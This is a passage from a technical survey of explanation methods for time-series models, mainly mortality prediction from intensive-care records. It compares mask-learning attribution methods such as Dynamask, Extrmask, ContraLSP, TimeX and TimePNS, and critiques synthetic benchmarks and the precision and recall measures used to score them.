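| WinIT | No | Outputs at every hour | Generator for the removed feature over several hours |
| Temporal saliency rescaling | No | Same as the underlying method | Zero, plus any baseline of the underlying method |
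| TIMING | Yes | Gradients | Zero, with random segments retained |

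## Methods that learn a mask or a substitute model

Gradient methods, occlusion and Shapley values score each cell by how the prediction responds to changes that the method fixes in advance. A mask method searches instead for a set of cells that together account for the prediction. It gives every cell a number *m*(*t*, *d*) between 0 and 1. At 1 the cell keeps its real value, at 0 a replacement *r*(*t*, *d*) takes its place, and in between the two mix. The model then receives the altered record

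*x̃* = *m* ⊙ *x* + (1 − *m*) ⊙ *r*

Mask-learning methods adjust a mask step by step, much as in training a neural network, while the model under study stays fixed. The finished mask is the attribution.

### Preservation and deletion

A mask trained for preservation hides as much as possible while keeping the output the same. It minimises

λ × Σ *m*(*t*, *d*) + *L*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*x̃*))

where *L* measures how far the output moves and λ is the price of keeping a cell. A mask trained for deletion hides as little as possible while changing the output. It minimises

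λ × Σ (1 − *m*(*t*, *d*)) − *L*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*x̃*))

The important cells here are the hidden ones, so a cell's importance is 1 − *m*. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) traces both objectives to Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi's earlier work on images.

The two objectives can select different cells even when the program finds the best possible mask. The model in the earlier example outputs 0.9 if lactate exceeds 4 at hour 20 or hour 21, and 0.2 otherwise. Suppose a patient's lactate is 5 at both hours, the replacement is a normal value of 1, λ is 0.1, and *L* is the absolute change in output.

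| Cells that keep their real value | Output | Preservation loss | Deletion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hours | 0.9 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Hour 20 only | 0.9 | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 |
| Hour 21 only | 0.9 | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 | 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 |

Preservation keeps only one of the two readings, because keeping the second adds 0.1 to the penalty without changing the output. Either reading would do equally well, so which hour appears dark on the map depends on arbitrary details of the optimisation. Deletion marks both hours, because the output falls only when both readings are removed. Each mask is a correct solution to its own problem, but a doctor who saw only the preservation mask could conclude that the model ignored the other reading.

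Intermediate mask values are harder to interpret. If hour 20 has a mask value of 0.76, the model receives 0.76 × 5 + 0.24 × 1 = 4.04, which still exceeds 4. Lowering the mask value from 1 to 0.76 therefore reduces the penalty for that hour by about a quarter without changing the output. The value 0.76 shows how far the reading can move towards normal before the prediction changes, which is not quite the same as the reading's importance.

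### Dynamask

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, brought these masks to multivariate time series. Their method, Dynamask, fits a separate mask for each patient and builds the replacement from the same feature's values at other hours. They offer three versions:

- The temporal Gaussian blur takes a weighted average of the feature over all hours. An hour *t*′ gets the weight exp(−(*t* − *t*′)² / 2σ²), where σ = σmax × (1 − *m*). A cell with *m* = 1 stays sharp, and a lower *m* brings in more distant hours.
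- The moving average replaces the value with the mean of the hours from *t* − *W* to *t* + *W*.
- The past average uses only the hours from *t* − *W* to *t*, which suits forecasting, where later values are unknown.

On synthetic data in which a third of the cells were informative, masks fitted with different versions agreed on 80 to 85% of cells. Two random masks that each selected a third of the cells would agree on about 56%. The choice of version therefore had a modest effect on this data.

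All three versions work poorly on flat stretches. If a patient's lactate stays at 5 for the whole stay, its average over any window is also 5, so masking it changes nothing. A preservation mask can then hide every lactate cell without affecting the prediction, and a deletion mask has no effect when it selects one, even if the model relies heavily on lactate. Repeated laboratory results make such stretches common in intensive-care records.

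Dynamask controls the size of the mask with an area constraint instead of a penalty per cell. The user chooses a fraction *a* of cells to highlight. The program sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and penalises their squared distance from a list of zeros followed by ones, in which a fraction *a* of the entries are ones. With 1,536 cells and *a* = 0.1, the list has about 1,382 zeros and 154 ones. The penalty also pushes values towards 0 or 1, which makes the map easier to read. Its weight starts small and typically grows a thousandfold during fitting, so the program finds useful cells before it forces each value towards 0 or 1. An optional term penalises jumps in the mask from one hour to the next.

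Crabbé and van der Schaar propose choosing *a* by fitting masks of several sizes and taking the smallest that reproduces the prediction within a set tolerance. In one group of synthetic tests they fitted 50 masks per series, with areas from 0.1% to 5%, and kept the one with the lowest error. They stopped at 5% because the error levelled off there, which was also the true share of informative cells. Enguehard objects that fitting so many masks takes a lot of computation and that the right area is unclear for complex data.

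Crabbé and van der Schaar fixed the area at 10% for their intensive-care records instead of using this search. They trained the masks for deletion, with a moving average wide enough to cover the entire stay. Their deletion variant reverses the mask during training, so a high value still means an important cell. Dynamask's results on hospital data therefore come from a deletion objective, although later papers usually cite the method for its preservation masks. Fitting took 3.58 seconds per patient.

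### Learning the replacement values

Enguehard's method, Extrmask, learns the replacement values together with the mask. He argues that a local average is a poor substitute when a pattern repeats over long periods. If a signal spikes regularly, flattening one ordinary spike creates an unusual record, and the resulting change in the model's output may make that spike look important. Another ordinary spike would be a better replacement.

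He therefore sets *r* = *N*(*x*), where *N* is a recurrent network that reads the record in both directions. One might let such a network rewrite the record without any mask, but Enguehard points out that it could pack the information from the whole record into a few cells and leave the rest blank. The mask prevents this by tying each cell either to its own value or to its replacement. The full loss has three terms:

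λ₁ × Σ|*m*| + λ₂ × Σ|*N*(*x*)| + *L*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*x̃*))

The λ₁ term stops the mask from keeping every cell, and the *L* term stops it from hiding cells that the prediction depends on. The λ₂ term stops the network from copying the record by pulling the replacements towards zero, the average across patients. Without it, *N*(*x*) = *x* and a mask of zeros would make the other two terms zero and leave the explanation empty.

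Enguehard set both weights to 1 in the main experiments and varied them on synthetic data in which one of three features is informative at each step. The table below gives the areas under the precision and recall curves (AUP and AUR), averaged over five runs. AUP is the share of selected cells that are informative, averaged over all cut-offs for selecting a cell. AUR is the share of informative cells that the mask selects, averaged in the same way.

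| AUP / AUR | λ₁ = 0.1 | λ₁ = 1 | λ₁ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ₂ = 0.1 | 0.65 / 0.83 | 0.95 / 0.08 | 0.32 / 0.16 |
| λ₂ = 1 | 0.63 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.30 / 0.16 |
| λ₂ = 10 | 0.65 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.74 | 0.99 / 0.26 |
| λ₂ = 100 | 0.65 / 0.84 | 0.90 / 0.74 | 0.99 / 0.27 |

With λ₁ at 1, raising λ₂ from 1 to 100 has little effect, but lowering it to 0.1 lets the network imitate the record, and the mask then finds almost none of the informative cells. Results are also much worse when λ₁ is changed tenfold in either direction, because a low value keeps many irrelevant cells and a high value hides nearly everything. This makes the weights hard to choose for real records, which have no planted answer to check them against.

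Training for deletion gave lower precision here than training for preservation (AUP 0.346 against 0.885) but higher recall (AUR 0.863 against 0.781). The deletion loss in this comparison differs from the one given above. Enguehard trained the deletion version to approach the model's output for a record of all zeros, because "as far as possible from the original output" is a vague target for an optimiser.

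The learned replacements may also matter less than the name "learned perturbations" suggests. On the intensive-care data, Enguehard replaced the top 20% of cells with each patient's average over time and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability. The fall was 0.0153 for Extrmask, 0.0136 for a version that always used zero as the replacement, and only 0.0002 for Dynamask. With a network that read only past hours, the fall was 0.0176. Most of the lead over Dynamask therefore remained without any learned replacement. Enguehard suggests that many readings vary little during a stay, so replacing them with the patient's average barely changes them, while replacing them with zero does. Extrmask and Dynamask also control mask size differently, which may explain part of the gap.

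Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, see a different weakness in Extrmask: a replacement close to the original can carry the very information that the mask is supposed to hide. Their method, ContraLSP, trains the replacements to resemble those of dissimilar patients. It sorts the replacement records into two groups by similarity. For each record it measures the average distance *D*own to its nearest neighbours in the same group and the average distance *D*other to random members of the other group. The loss is

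max(0, *D*other − *D*own − *b*) + Σ|*r*|

with *b* = 1. If *D*other is 4 and *D*own is 2, the first term is 1, and training pulls the replacement towards the other group. Liu and colleagues describe the aim as making the other group closer by a margin of *b*, but the formula as written is more lenient and penalises only records for which the other group is more than *b* farther away. The groups also need not correspond to death and survival, since the method never uses the labels. Liu and colleagues concede that the resulting contrast may be too weak.

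ContraLSP also changes the mask itself, giving each cell a gate, *m* = min(1, max(0, μ′ + ε)), where μ′ is a learned number and ε is random noise added during training. The penalty is the expected number of gates that are at least partly open. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, a half-open gate (μ′ = 0.5) adds 0.84 to the penalty and a fully open one (μ′ = 1) adds 0.98. Because half-opening a gate lowers the penalty so little, the gates tend towards fully open or fully closed. To keep the mask from changing abruptly over time, a small network takes each feature's whole time course as input and adjusts how sharply its gates switch.

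The smoothing mattered more than the contrastive training that gives the method its name. On two synthetic datasets, the full method reached an AUP of 0.98 and 0.90, compared with 0.97 and 0.88 without the contrastive loss and 0.92 and 0.77 without the smoothing network. On another synthetic test, the method's replacements diverged from the original data more than Extrmask's did (0.039 versus 0.022), but less than zeros (0.052) or means (0.073). Liu and colleagues accept this because a good replacement must be both realistic and uninformative, and these aims conflict, since a perfect copy of the record would be entirely realistic but hide nothing.

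### TimeX and TimeX++

TimeX avoids giving altered records to the original model at all. Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, train a substitute that imitates it:

1. A generator network reads the record and gives each cell a probability of being kept.
2. The program draws a mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities and replaces the hidden cells.
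3. A copy of the original network, which training adapts to masked records, processes the result.

Training compares the copy with the original on pairs of records. Each network turns a record into a list of internal numbers, and the similarity between two records' lists should be the same in both networks. If two patients have a similarity of 0.8 in the original and 0.5 in the copy, the pair adds (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 to the loss. A related term compares the difference between the two patients' predictions across the networks. Further terms pull the keeping probabilities towards a preset rate, 0.5 by default, and discourage abrupt changes over time. These probabilities are the attribution. Once trained, the generator can explain a new patient without fitting a new mask.

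Queen and colleagues require masks of zeros and ones because partial masking can reverse a ranking of importance. Suppose a model responds when one reading is larger than another, and the readings are 10 and 4. Mask values of 0.5 and 1 turn them into 5 and 4. The first reading is still larger, so the model still responds, but the mask values rank the second reading as twice as important.

The TimeX paper tested its method on ECGs, using the QRS complex, the tall spike of each heartbeat, as the correct region for detecting abnormal rhythms. TimeX scored 0.472 on AUPRC, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a ranking puts the correct cells first. Integrated gradients scored 0.418. TimeX fell to 0.370 when trained only on predictions and to 0.162 when trained only on internal distances, so it needs both. But the correct region was chosen from medical knowledge, so this test measures plausibility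 at least as much as faithfulness.

A mask learned with a substitute model shows which cells the substitute uses, and the substitute may have learned to predict without cells that the original model uses. In the lactate example, a substitute that always receives only hour 20 can match the original's predictions perfectly without using hour 21. The generator and the substitute are also trained together, so the generator could in principle encode the class in the positions of the kept cells, regardless of their values.

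TimeX++ returns to the original model but first tries to make the masked record realistic. It starts from the information bottleneck, a principle for finding a short summary *X*′ of an input *X* that still predicts the output *Y*:

minimise *I*(*X*; *X*′) − α × *I*(*X*′; *Y*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term favours a small explanation and the second an informative one. Neither is practical to calculate for long multivariate records. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, therefore substitute quantities that a program can calculate:

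*L*label + α × *L*mask + β × (*L*distribution + *L*bound)

*L*label compares the original model's output for a generated record with the output the explanation should produce. *L*mask keeps the mask compact and continuous. The last two terms limit how far the generated record can deviate.

This 2026 version uses the same loss for two tasks. To explain a prediction, a generator turns the masked record into a smoother one that should receive the same prediction. To show what would change the prediction, the program sets another class as the target and alters mainly the cells inside the mask. On the ECG data, these alterations reached the target class in 85% of cases while changing about 8% of the record. Another method, AB-CF, reached it in every case but changed 70% of the record.

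For the ordinary explanations, Zheng and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.660 on the ECG data, compared with 0.472 for TimeX. Their claim that the generated records are realistic is less certain, because the generator's target combines the patient's kept values with random background values, and a record close to that target can still be unusual. The generator also receives the complete record, including the hidden cells, and only the penalties prevent it from passing their contents to the model.

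*TimeSAE* (2026) builds explanations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each record using a few of its many components and then reconstructs the record from them. The explanations therefore refer to learned patterns rather than single cells.

### Sufficient but not necessary

The lactate example shows what a preservation mask can miss. Keeping hour 20 is sufficient for the prediction of 0.9, but hour 20 isn't necessary, because the prediction survives its removal. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, argue that most mask methods, including Dynamask, Extrmask, TimeX and TimeX++, look mainly for sufficient cells and that training should also reward necessary ones. They borrow a definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation:

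PNS = probability that the predicted class stays the same when only the selected cells remain, and changes when a replacement hides the selected cells

The PNS is 0 for hour 20 alone and 1 for both hours together. It would also be 1 if an irrelevant potassium reading were included with both hours, so this criterion still needs a penalty on size.

Ma and colleagues' own example is an ECG of a heart attack, in which part of the trace, the ST segment, rises in some leads and falls in the opposite ones. They suppose that either sign alone preserves the model's diagnosis, but that hiding the rise reverses it while hiding the fall does not. This requires the rest of the recording to count against the diagnosis, because otherwise the fall alone should preserve it when the rise is hidden. If the two signs were interchangeable, hiding one at a time would make both seem unimportant, as occlusion does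 with the duplicated lactates.

Ma and colleagues' method, TimePNS, partly addresses this. It trains in two stages. The first produces an ordinary preservation mask and learns a small set of hidden factors behind the readings, including how each factor affects others in the same hour and later. The second sets one factor at a time to a reference value, calculates the effect on the factors that depend on it, converts the result back into a record and measures how far the predicted class's probability falls. These falls train a gate that adjusts the mask to favour necessary cells. The second stage runs only on records whose first mask already preserves the prediction.

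Suppose the hidden factor behind lactate at hour 20 also drives lactate at hour 21. Lowering lactate at hour 20 then lowers both readings, and the output drops by 0.7. Lowering it at hour 21 leaves the hour-20 reading high, and the output doesn't change. TimePNS would assign the importance to the earlier reading, although the mortality model treats the two identically. The difference in scores comes from the learned model of how readings influence one another, and an error in that model would produce a wrong score.

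The problem also arises in practice. Ma and colleagues let each method select half of the time steps in one recording from an epilepsy dataset, and every selection was enough to preserve the prediction. Removing the steps that TimeX selected lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001, so the other half was also enough. Removing the steps selected by TimeX++ and TimePNS lowered it by 0.514 and 0.740, respectively.

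It is less clear that training for necessity gives better explanations overall. Ma et al. and Zheng et al. both report AUPRC on three synthetic datasets with planted patterns, and their figures match for TimeX but not for TimeX++.

| AUPRC | TimeX | TimeX++ in Ma and colleagues | TimePNS | TimeX++ in Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqComb-MV | 0.688 | 0.666 | 0.746 | 0.759 |
| LowVar | 0.867 | 0.896 | 0.919 | 0.947 |
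| FreqShapes | 0.832 | 0.829 | 0.857 | 0.891 |

TimePNS scores highest on all three datasets in one paper, but the other paper reports higher scores for TimeX++ than those TimePNS achieved. The 2026 revision may have improved TimeX++, or the two groups may have run it differently. Ma and colleagues list the computation needed for repeated interventions as a limitation, and they did not test on intensive-care records.

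### Direction and the choice of replacement

Most masks are unsigned, so a value near 1 means that the prediction depends on the cell but doesn't show in which direction. Enguehard calls this an inherent limitation of such methods and says fixing it would be valuable in healthcare. TimePNS counts only interventions that lower the predicted class's probability, which favours supporting evidence, but its final mask is also unsigned. The counterfactual mode of TimeX++ comes closer to giving a direction, since it shows whether a reading would have to rise or fall to change the prediction.

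Every mask also depends on the replacement used in training. In the lactate example, the replacement was a normal value of 1. Suppose the program instead used the patient's average, 4.2. Hiding both readings would then leave the output at 0.9, because 4.2 still exceeds the threshold of 4. The best preservation mask would keep neither reading, at a loss of 0, and the map would show lactate as irrelevant even though the model uses only lactate.

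## Synthetic tests with rare informative time steps or features

Synthetic records come closest to having known correct explanations, because researchers choose which cells in the grid of time steps and features are informative and fill the rest with noise. In the designs that became standard, at most 5% of the grid carries the signal, either in a few time steps or in a few features.

Ismail and colleagues trained networks on synthetic data with planted informative cells, while Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the network with a formula. Integrated gradients often identifies the planted cells little better than chance when applied to the trained networks, but almost perfectly when the model is a formula.

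### The benchmark with trained networks

Ismail and colleagues built each record as a grid of 50 features by 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells, and filled it with noise from one of seven processes. The simplest draws each value independently from a standard normal distribution. Two others add noise to a wave, and three make each value depend on earlier ones. The last draws random curves from a mixture of Gaussian processes. In most datasets, they then added 1 to chosen cells in positive-class records and subtracted 1 in negative-class records.

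They arranged the chosen cells in ten layouts, which with seven kinds of noise gave 70 datasets:

- Four layouts use a box of informative cells, either in the middle of the grid or in a position that varies between records. A full-sized box covers more than 35% of the cells and a small one under 10%.
- Two Rare Time layouts make most features informative during a short window, which is either fixed or moving.
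- Two Rare Feature layouts make a small group of features informative at most time steps, again either fixed or moving.
- In two positional layouts, the classes differ in where the signal lies and not in its value.

A Rare Time record resembles that of a patient with a brief crisis in which almost every reading changes. A Rare Feature record is like that of a patient whose lactate stays abnormal for most of the stay while everything else looks normal. Each record has fewer than 125 informative cells.

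The benchmark covered ten scoring methods and four networks: an LSTM (a recurrent network similar to a GRU), an LSTM with attention to inputs from different time steps, a transformer, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis. Ismail and colleagues reported results only for networks that classified more than 95% of records correctly.

A network can reach this accuracy without using all the planted cells. With independent normal noise and a fixed layout, it could add up *n* informative cells and choose the class by the sign of the total. The total averages +*n* or −*n*, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of √*n*, so for *n* = 3 the sign is right about 96% of the time. A network could therefore qualify for the benchmark by using three planted cells and ignoring a hundred others, and a faithful attribution would highlight only those three.

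### Masking a share of the saliency

Partly for this reason, Ismail and colleagues also masked the top-ranked cells and measured how far the network's accuracy fell. They changed the usual procedure in two ways. First, they masked the highest-ranked cells that together held 10% of the total saliency, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, instead of masking a fixed number of cells. They did this because scores typically fall off exponentially with rank, so cells close in rank may have very different scores. Second, they replaced masked values with new draws from the original distribution, which they knew because they had made the data.

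They argue that these draws keep the altered records within the training distribution. This is true of individual values, but less so of whole records. Every training record contained the complete signal, so a record with half its signal replaced by noise still differs from those the network was trained on. Redrawing single cells can also break up a smooth wave. Even so, these draws are much less disruptive than a block of zeros.

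Masking by share also means that methods remove different numbers of cells. A method that concentrates its scores might reach 50% of the total with 20 cells, while one that spreads them evenly over the grid would need 1,250. The second method could cause a steeper fall in accuracy just because it removes more of the record.

### Precision and recall on a small grid

Suppose a record has three hours and three features, and only lactate and blood pressure at hour 2 are informative. A method distributes 100 points of saliency as follows, with the informative cells in bold.

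| | Lactate | Blood pressure | Sodium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hour 2 | **40** | **10** | 30 |
| Hour 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Precision is the share of selected cells that are informative, and recall is the share of informative cells that the method selects. The top 70% of the saliency consists of lactate and sodium at hour 2. One of these two cells is informative, and one of the two informative cells is among them, so plain counting gives a precision and a recall of 0.5. Ismail and colleagues instead weight every cell by its saliency:

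weighted precision = saliency of selected informative cells / saliency of all selected cells = 40 / 70 = 0.57

weighted recall = saliency of selected informative cells / saliency of all informative cells = 40 / 50 = 0.80

| Share of saliency selected | Cells selected | Weighted precision / recall | Plain precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.50 |
| 70% | 2 | 0.57 / 0.80 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
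| 80% | 3 | 0.63 / 1.00 | 0.67 / 1.00 |
| 100% | 9 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.22 / 1.00 |

AUP and AUR are precision and recall, respectively, averaged over the cut-offs. In this benchmark, the cut-offs are shares of the total saliency. A third measure, AUPR, is the area under the precision-recall curve.

Weighted recall penalises the worst mistakes too little. If the method gave blood pressure at hour 2 a score of 0 instead of 10, it would miss that cell completely, yet its weighted recall at the 70% cut-off would rise from 40/50 to 40/40.

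The benchmark also measures precision and recall separately for time steps and features. A time step counts as informative if any feature is informative at that step, and a feature counts as informative if it is informative at any step. In the small grid, hour 2 correctly receives 80 of the 100 points. But sodium, which is never informative, receives 37 points in total, more than twice as many as blood pressure.

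### The right hour but the wrong feature

The small grid illustrates the finding that led to temporal saliency rescaling, which was that saliency maps identified the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every feature within them. On the Rare Time data, this made recall for features very high and precision very low. In intensive care, such a map might correctly highlight hour 30 without showing a doctor whether lactate or sodium mattered. On the Rare Feature data, many combinations of network and method failed to find the informative features at all.

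The low precision is harder to explain by the network's behavior than low recall would be. If the network uses only three planted cells, an attribution would miss the others, but that doesn't explain why it highlights noise. The network may also respond somewhat to noise cells, since training on a limited number of records can make it sensitive to them by chance. Comparing the attribution with the planted layout can't show how much of the error comes from the network and how much from the method.

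Ismail and colleagues found that precision and recall depended more on the network than on the explanation method, with no clear differences between methods. For comparison, they shuffled the scores of a randomly chosen method. On the LSTM, masking by real scores did not clearly reduce accuracy more than masking by shuffled scores. On the TCN, masking by plain gradient and SmoothGrad scores caused the steepest drops in accuracy on every dataset.

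In a further experiment, Ismail and colleagues changed only the shape of the input. They gave a TCN images of handwritten digits as time series. The saliency maps were easy to read when each digit was one feature over 784 time steps, but much less clear with two features over 392 steps or 28 features over 28 steps. An ordinary image network also produced good maps on the planted data. Ismail and colleagues conclude that the methods break down when time and features are both present, but they do not establish the mathematical reason. They also warn against simply treating time series as images, which often makes the predictions worse.

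In most cases, the methods with the steepest falls in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall did not show that a method had found the planted cells. The table gives results for the TCN, including temporal saliency rescaling (TSR) applied to the plain gradient. The accuracy area is the area under the accuracy curve during masking, so a lower number means a steeper fall.

| Method | Middle box: AUP / AUR | Middle box: accuracy area | Moving box: AUP / AUR | Moving box: accuracy area |
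|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 / 0.457 | 64.90 | 0.229 / 0.394 | 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 / 0.451 | 64.00 | 0.247 / 0.395 | 92.90 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 / 0.452 | 68.30 | 0.288 / 0.435 | 94.05 |
| TSR with gradient | 0.381 / 0.471 | 62.20 | 0.326 / 0.456 | 84.00 |

SmoothGrad beats DeepSHAP in the masking test on both datasets, but DeepSHAP has higher precision and recall on both. This may be because SmoothGrad spreads its scores more widely, so masking removes more cells at each step. Or the network may rely on only some of the planted cells, in which case masking could be the better test.

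Rescaling raised the gradient's AUPR from 0.331 to 0.399 on the middle box and from 0.225 to 0.335 on the moving box. It also made the saliency maps clearer for most methods, though not for SmoothGrad or GradientSHAP. How good these scores are depends on the size of the box, because a random ranking's expected precision equals the share of informative cells. If the table describes full-sized boxes, where that share is above 35%, even the rescaled scores are close to chance, but for small boxes, where it is below 10%, they would be several times better than chance.

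### A formula in place of the network

A year later, Crabbé and van der Schaar kept the idea of rare features and rare times but removed the trained network. In its place they used a formula whose output at time *t* is

*f*(*t*) = Σ *x*(*t*, *d*)² over the chosen features, if *t* is a chosen time, and 0 otherwise

In the rare-feature test, the formula uses 5 of the 50 features at 25 consecutive time steps. In the rare-time test, it uses 25 features at 5 consecutive time steps. Both designs have 125 informative cells, or 5% of the grid. Each input value is a weighted sum of the previous three values (weights 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, most recent first) plus normally distributed noise. The papers call this an ARMA process, although it has only the autoregressive part.

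They also defined AUP and AUR differently. They rescale each method's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, select all cells above a threshold, and count cells without weighting them. AUP and AUR are the averages of precision and recall as the threshold moves from 0 to 1. *TimeSAE* still uses these definitions in 2026. Scores under these definitions can't be compared with scores under the weighted ones from the 2020 benchmark.

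Later papers reused the design to test new methods. *CGS-Mask* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds a mask from strips of consecutive time steps and improves it with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidate masks over many generations. Each cell in the finished mask is 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues renamed the rare-feature test Rare-Observation and added versions with two groups of records. The output is a sum of squares for half of the 100 records and the square of a sum over a different set of cells for the other half. The table shows AUR for the rare-time test.

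| Method | Crabbé and van der Schaar | Lu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature occlusion | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Dynamask | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| CGS-Mask | – | 0.82 | – | – |
| Extrmask | – | – | 0.88 | 0.83 |
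| ContraLSP | – | – | 0.97 | 0.94 |

AUP is 0.99 or 1.00 for every result in this table, so only AUR separates the methods. The rare-feature results look similar, with an AUR of 0.58 for Dynamask, 0.81 for CGS-Mask, 1.00 for ContraLSP, and between 0.13 and 0.14 for occlusion and integrated gradients. When Lu and colleagues doubled the number of informative cells to 250 and placed them in random regions, CGS-Mask scored 0.79 and Dynamask 0.56.

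### Why a perfect ranking scores 0.14

AUR is the mean rescaled score of the informative cells. An informative cell with a rescaled score of 0.23 counts as found at every threshold up to 0.23 and as missed at every higher one, so it contributes 0.23 to the average. In the small grid, lactate at hour 2 rescales to 1 and blood pressure to (10 − 1) / (40 − 1) = 0.23, which gives an AUR of 0.62. This arithmetic suggests that Crabbé and van der Schaar are wrong to interpret their results as showing that Dynamask identifies a much larger share of the important cells than the older methods.

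With a zero baseline, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give each informative cell in the sum-of-squares formula a score of *x*², and every other cell a score of 0. A reading of 3 scores 9, and a reading of 0.5 scores 0.25. These scores are the cells' exact contributions to the output, and selecting every cell with a score above zero would find all 125 informative cells and no others. But among 125 normally distributed readings, the average square is only about 13% of the largest. A perfect attribution should therefore have an AUR of about 0.13, which is almost exactly what the papers report for these methods.

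CGS-Mask gives each cell a score of either zero or one, so its AUR is the share of informative cells it selects. Its AUR of 0.82 means it missed 18% of them. It still ranks far above integrated gradients in the table, although the scores from integrated gradients can be used to identify every informative cell.

The disagreement is about what a score should mean. If it should show whether the model uses a cell at all, each of the 125 cells should score 1, and ContraLSP comes close to this. If it should show how much the cell contributed, a reading near zero should score near zero, and AUR penalises the correct answer. A practical argument for AUR is that a reader of a saliency map would hardly notice a cell coloured at 1% of the maximum, though a different colour scale could solve this display problem.

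### Mask information and entropy

Crabbé and van der Schaar added two measures that also reward scores close to 0 or 1. For the set *A* of informative cells, with *m* as the rescaled score of each cell, they are

information = −Σ ln(1 − *m*)

entropy = −Σ [*m* ln *m* + (1 − *m*) ln(1 − *m*)]

Higher information is meant to show that the mask gives more weight to the informative cells, and lower entropy is meant to show that the mask is sharper. They compare ten cells, three with a score of 0.9 and seven with a score of 0, with ten cells that all score 0.5. The information is about 6.9 in both cases, but the entropy is 0.98 for the first ten and 6.93 for the second ten, because a score of 0.5 leaves it unclear whether a cell matters.

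Neither entropy nor information works well as a test of correctness. A mask that gives every informative cell a score of 0 has the best possible entropy, which is 0. CGS-Mask also has an entropy of 0 in all the tests because it uses only zeros and ones, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Information becomes infinite when a score reaches 1, so the software has to keep scores slightly below 1. ContraLSP's information on Rare-Observation is about 16.5 per informative cell, which corresponds to a score of 0.99999993, so the result mostly reflects the limit set in the software.

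The published figures also contain an unexplained discrepancy. The rare-time and rare-feature tests both have 125 informative cells, so integrated gradients should have about the same entropy in each. Liu and colleagues' totals come to about 48 per record in both tests. Crabbé and van der Schaar report 48.7 for rare time but only 11.1 for rare features. Most of their other methods show a similar gap, as do Lu and colleagues' entropies. Crabbé and van der Schaar's rare-feature sums may cover only some of the informative cells.

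### What each design can settle

The formula specifies exactly which cells the model uses. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose it because the correct importance is unknown on real data, and because results with a trained network depend on how well the network has learned. If a method fails on the formula, the cause is the method or the measure, not the model.

But a sum of squares is much simpler than a network that predicts mortality. Each cell contributes independently, so replacing one cell at a time gives exactly the right answer. The earlier example, in which either of two high lactates is enough for the prediction, could not occur in this design. The design therefore can't test whether a method handles duplicated readings, which are very common in hospital records. Liu and colleagues' two-group version squares a sum, which makes the cells interact, but it has no threshold that either of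 two cells could reach alone. The formula also has no internal layers, and Crabbé and van der Schaar excluded DeepLIFT and FIT as unsuited to it.

Newer tests mostly use trained networks again, but with other kinds of patterns added to the data. *ShapeX* (2025), which explains predictions through short characteristic segments of a series, used an LSTM on four synthetic datasets. Zheng and colleagues report results on more datasets, two of which appear below. AUPRC here is the same kind of area as AUPR.

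| Dataset | Integrated gradients: AUPRC / AUR | Dynamask: AUPRC / AUR |
|---|---|---|
| MCC-E | 0.475 / 0.462 | 0.400 / 0.037 |
| MCC-H | 0.514 / 0.497 | 0.418 / 0.010 |
| MTC-E | 0.247 / 0.486 | 0.124 / 0.009 |
| MTC-H | 0.445 / 0.365 | 0.234 / 0.028 |
| FreqShapes | 0.752 / 0.598 | 0.220 / 0.504 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.576 / 0.287 | 0.442 / 0.103 |

Integrated gradients beats Dynamask on both measures in all six datasets, whereas Dynamask had the better AUR on the formula. The patterns differ as well as the models, so training alone may not explain the reversal, but Dynamask's lead on the formula does not hold for all trained networks. ShapeX reached an AUPRC of 0.742 on MCC-E and 0.817 on MCC-H, though it looks for characteristic segments, which gives it an advantage if the planted signal is one.

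With a trained network, it is again uncertain which planted cells the model uses. Planting a decoy that a faithful explanation should reject partly addresses this problem. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) includes such a test for a forecasting model with a built-in mask. The mask reached an AUR of 0.76 to 0.79 on the decoy data and one other dataset, while no competing method exceeded 0.62, even though Dynamask and Extrmask were given the true share of informative cells. It did not have the highest AUP because it tended to select extra cells around each planted event. Software such as *xaitimesynth* (2026), a Python package for testing attributions on synthetic series, makes planted tests easier to run, but users still have to check what the network learned. They can change a planted signal and see whether the prediction responds before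 counting its omission from an attribution as an error.

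## Synthetic tests in which the relevant feature changes with a hidden state

In the rare-time and rare-feature tests, the same features carry the signal whenever it is present. In a patient's record, the features that matter can change over time. For example, blood pressure may matter most during a bleed, and lactate after it stops. Tonekaboni and colleagues created three synthetic datasets (Spike, State and Switch-Feature) to test whether attributions can follow such changes. Later researchers adopted State and Switch-Feature as standard tests.

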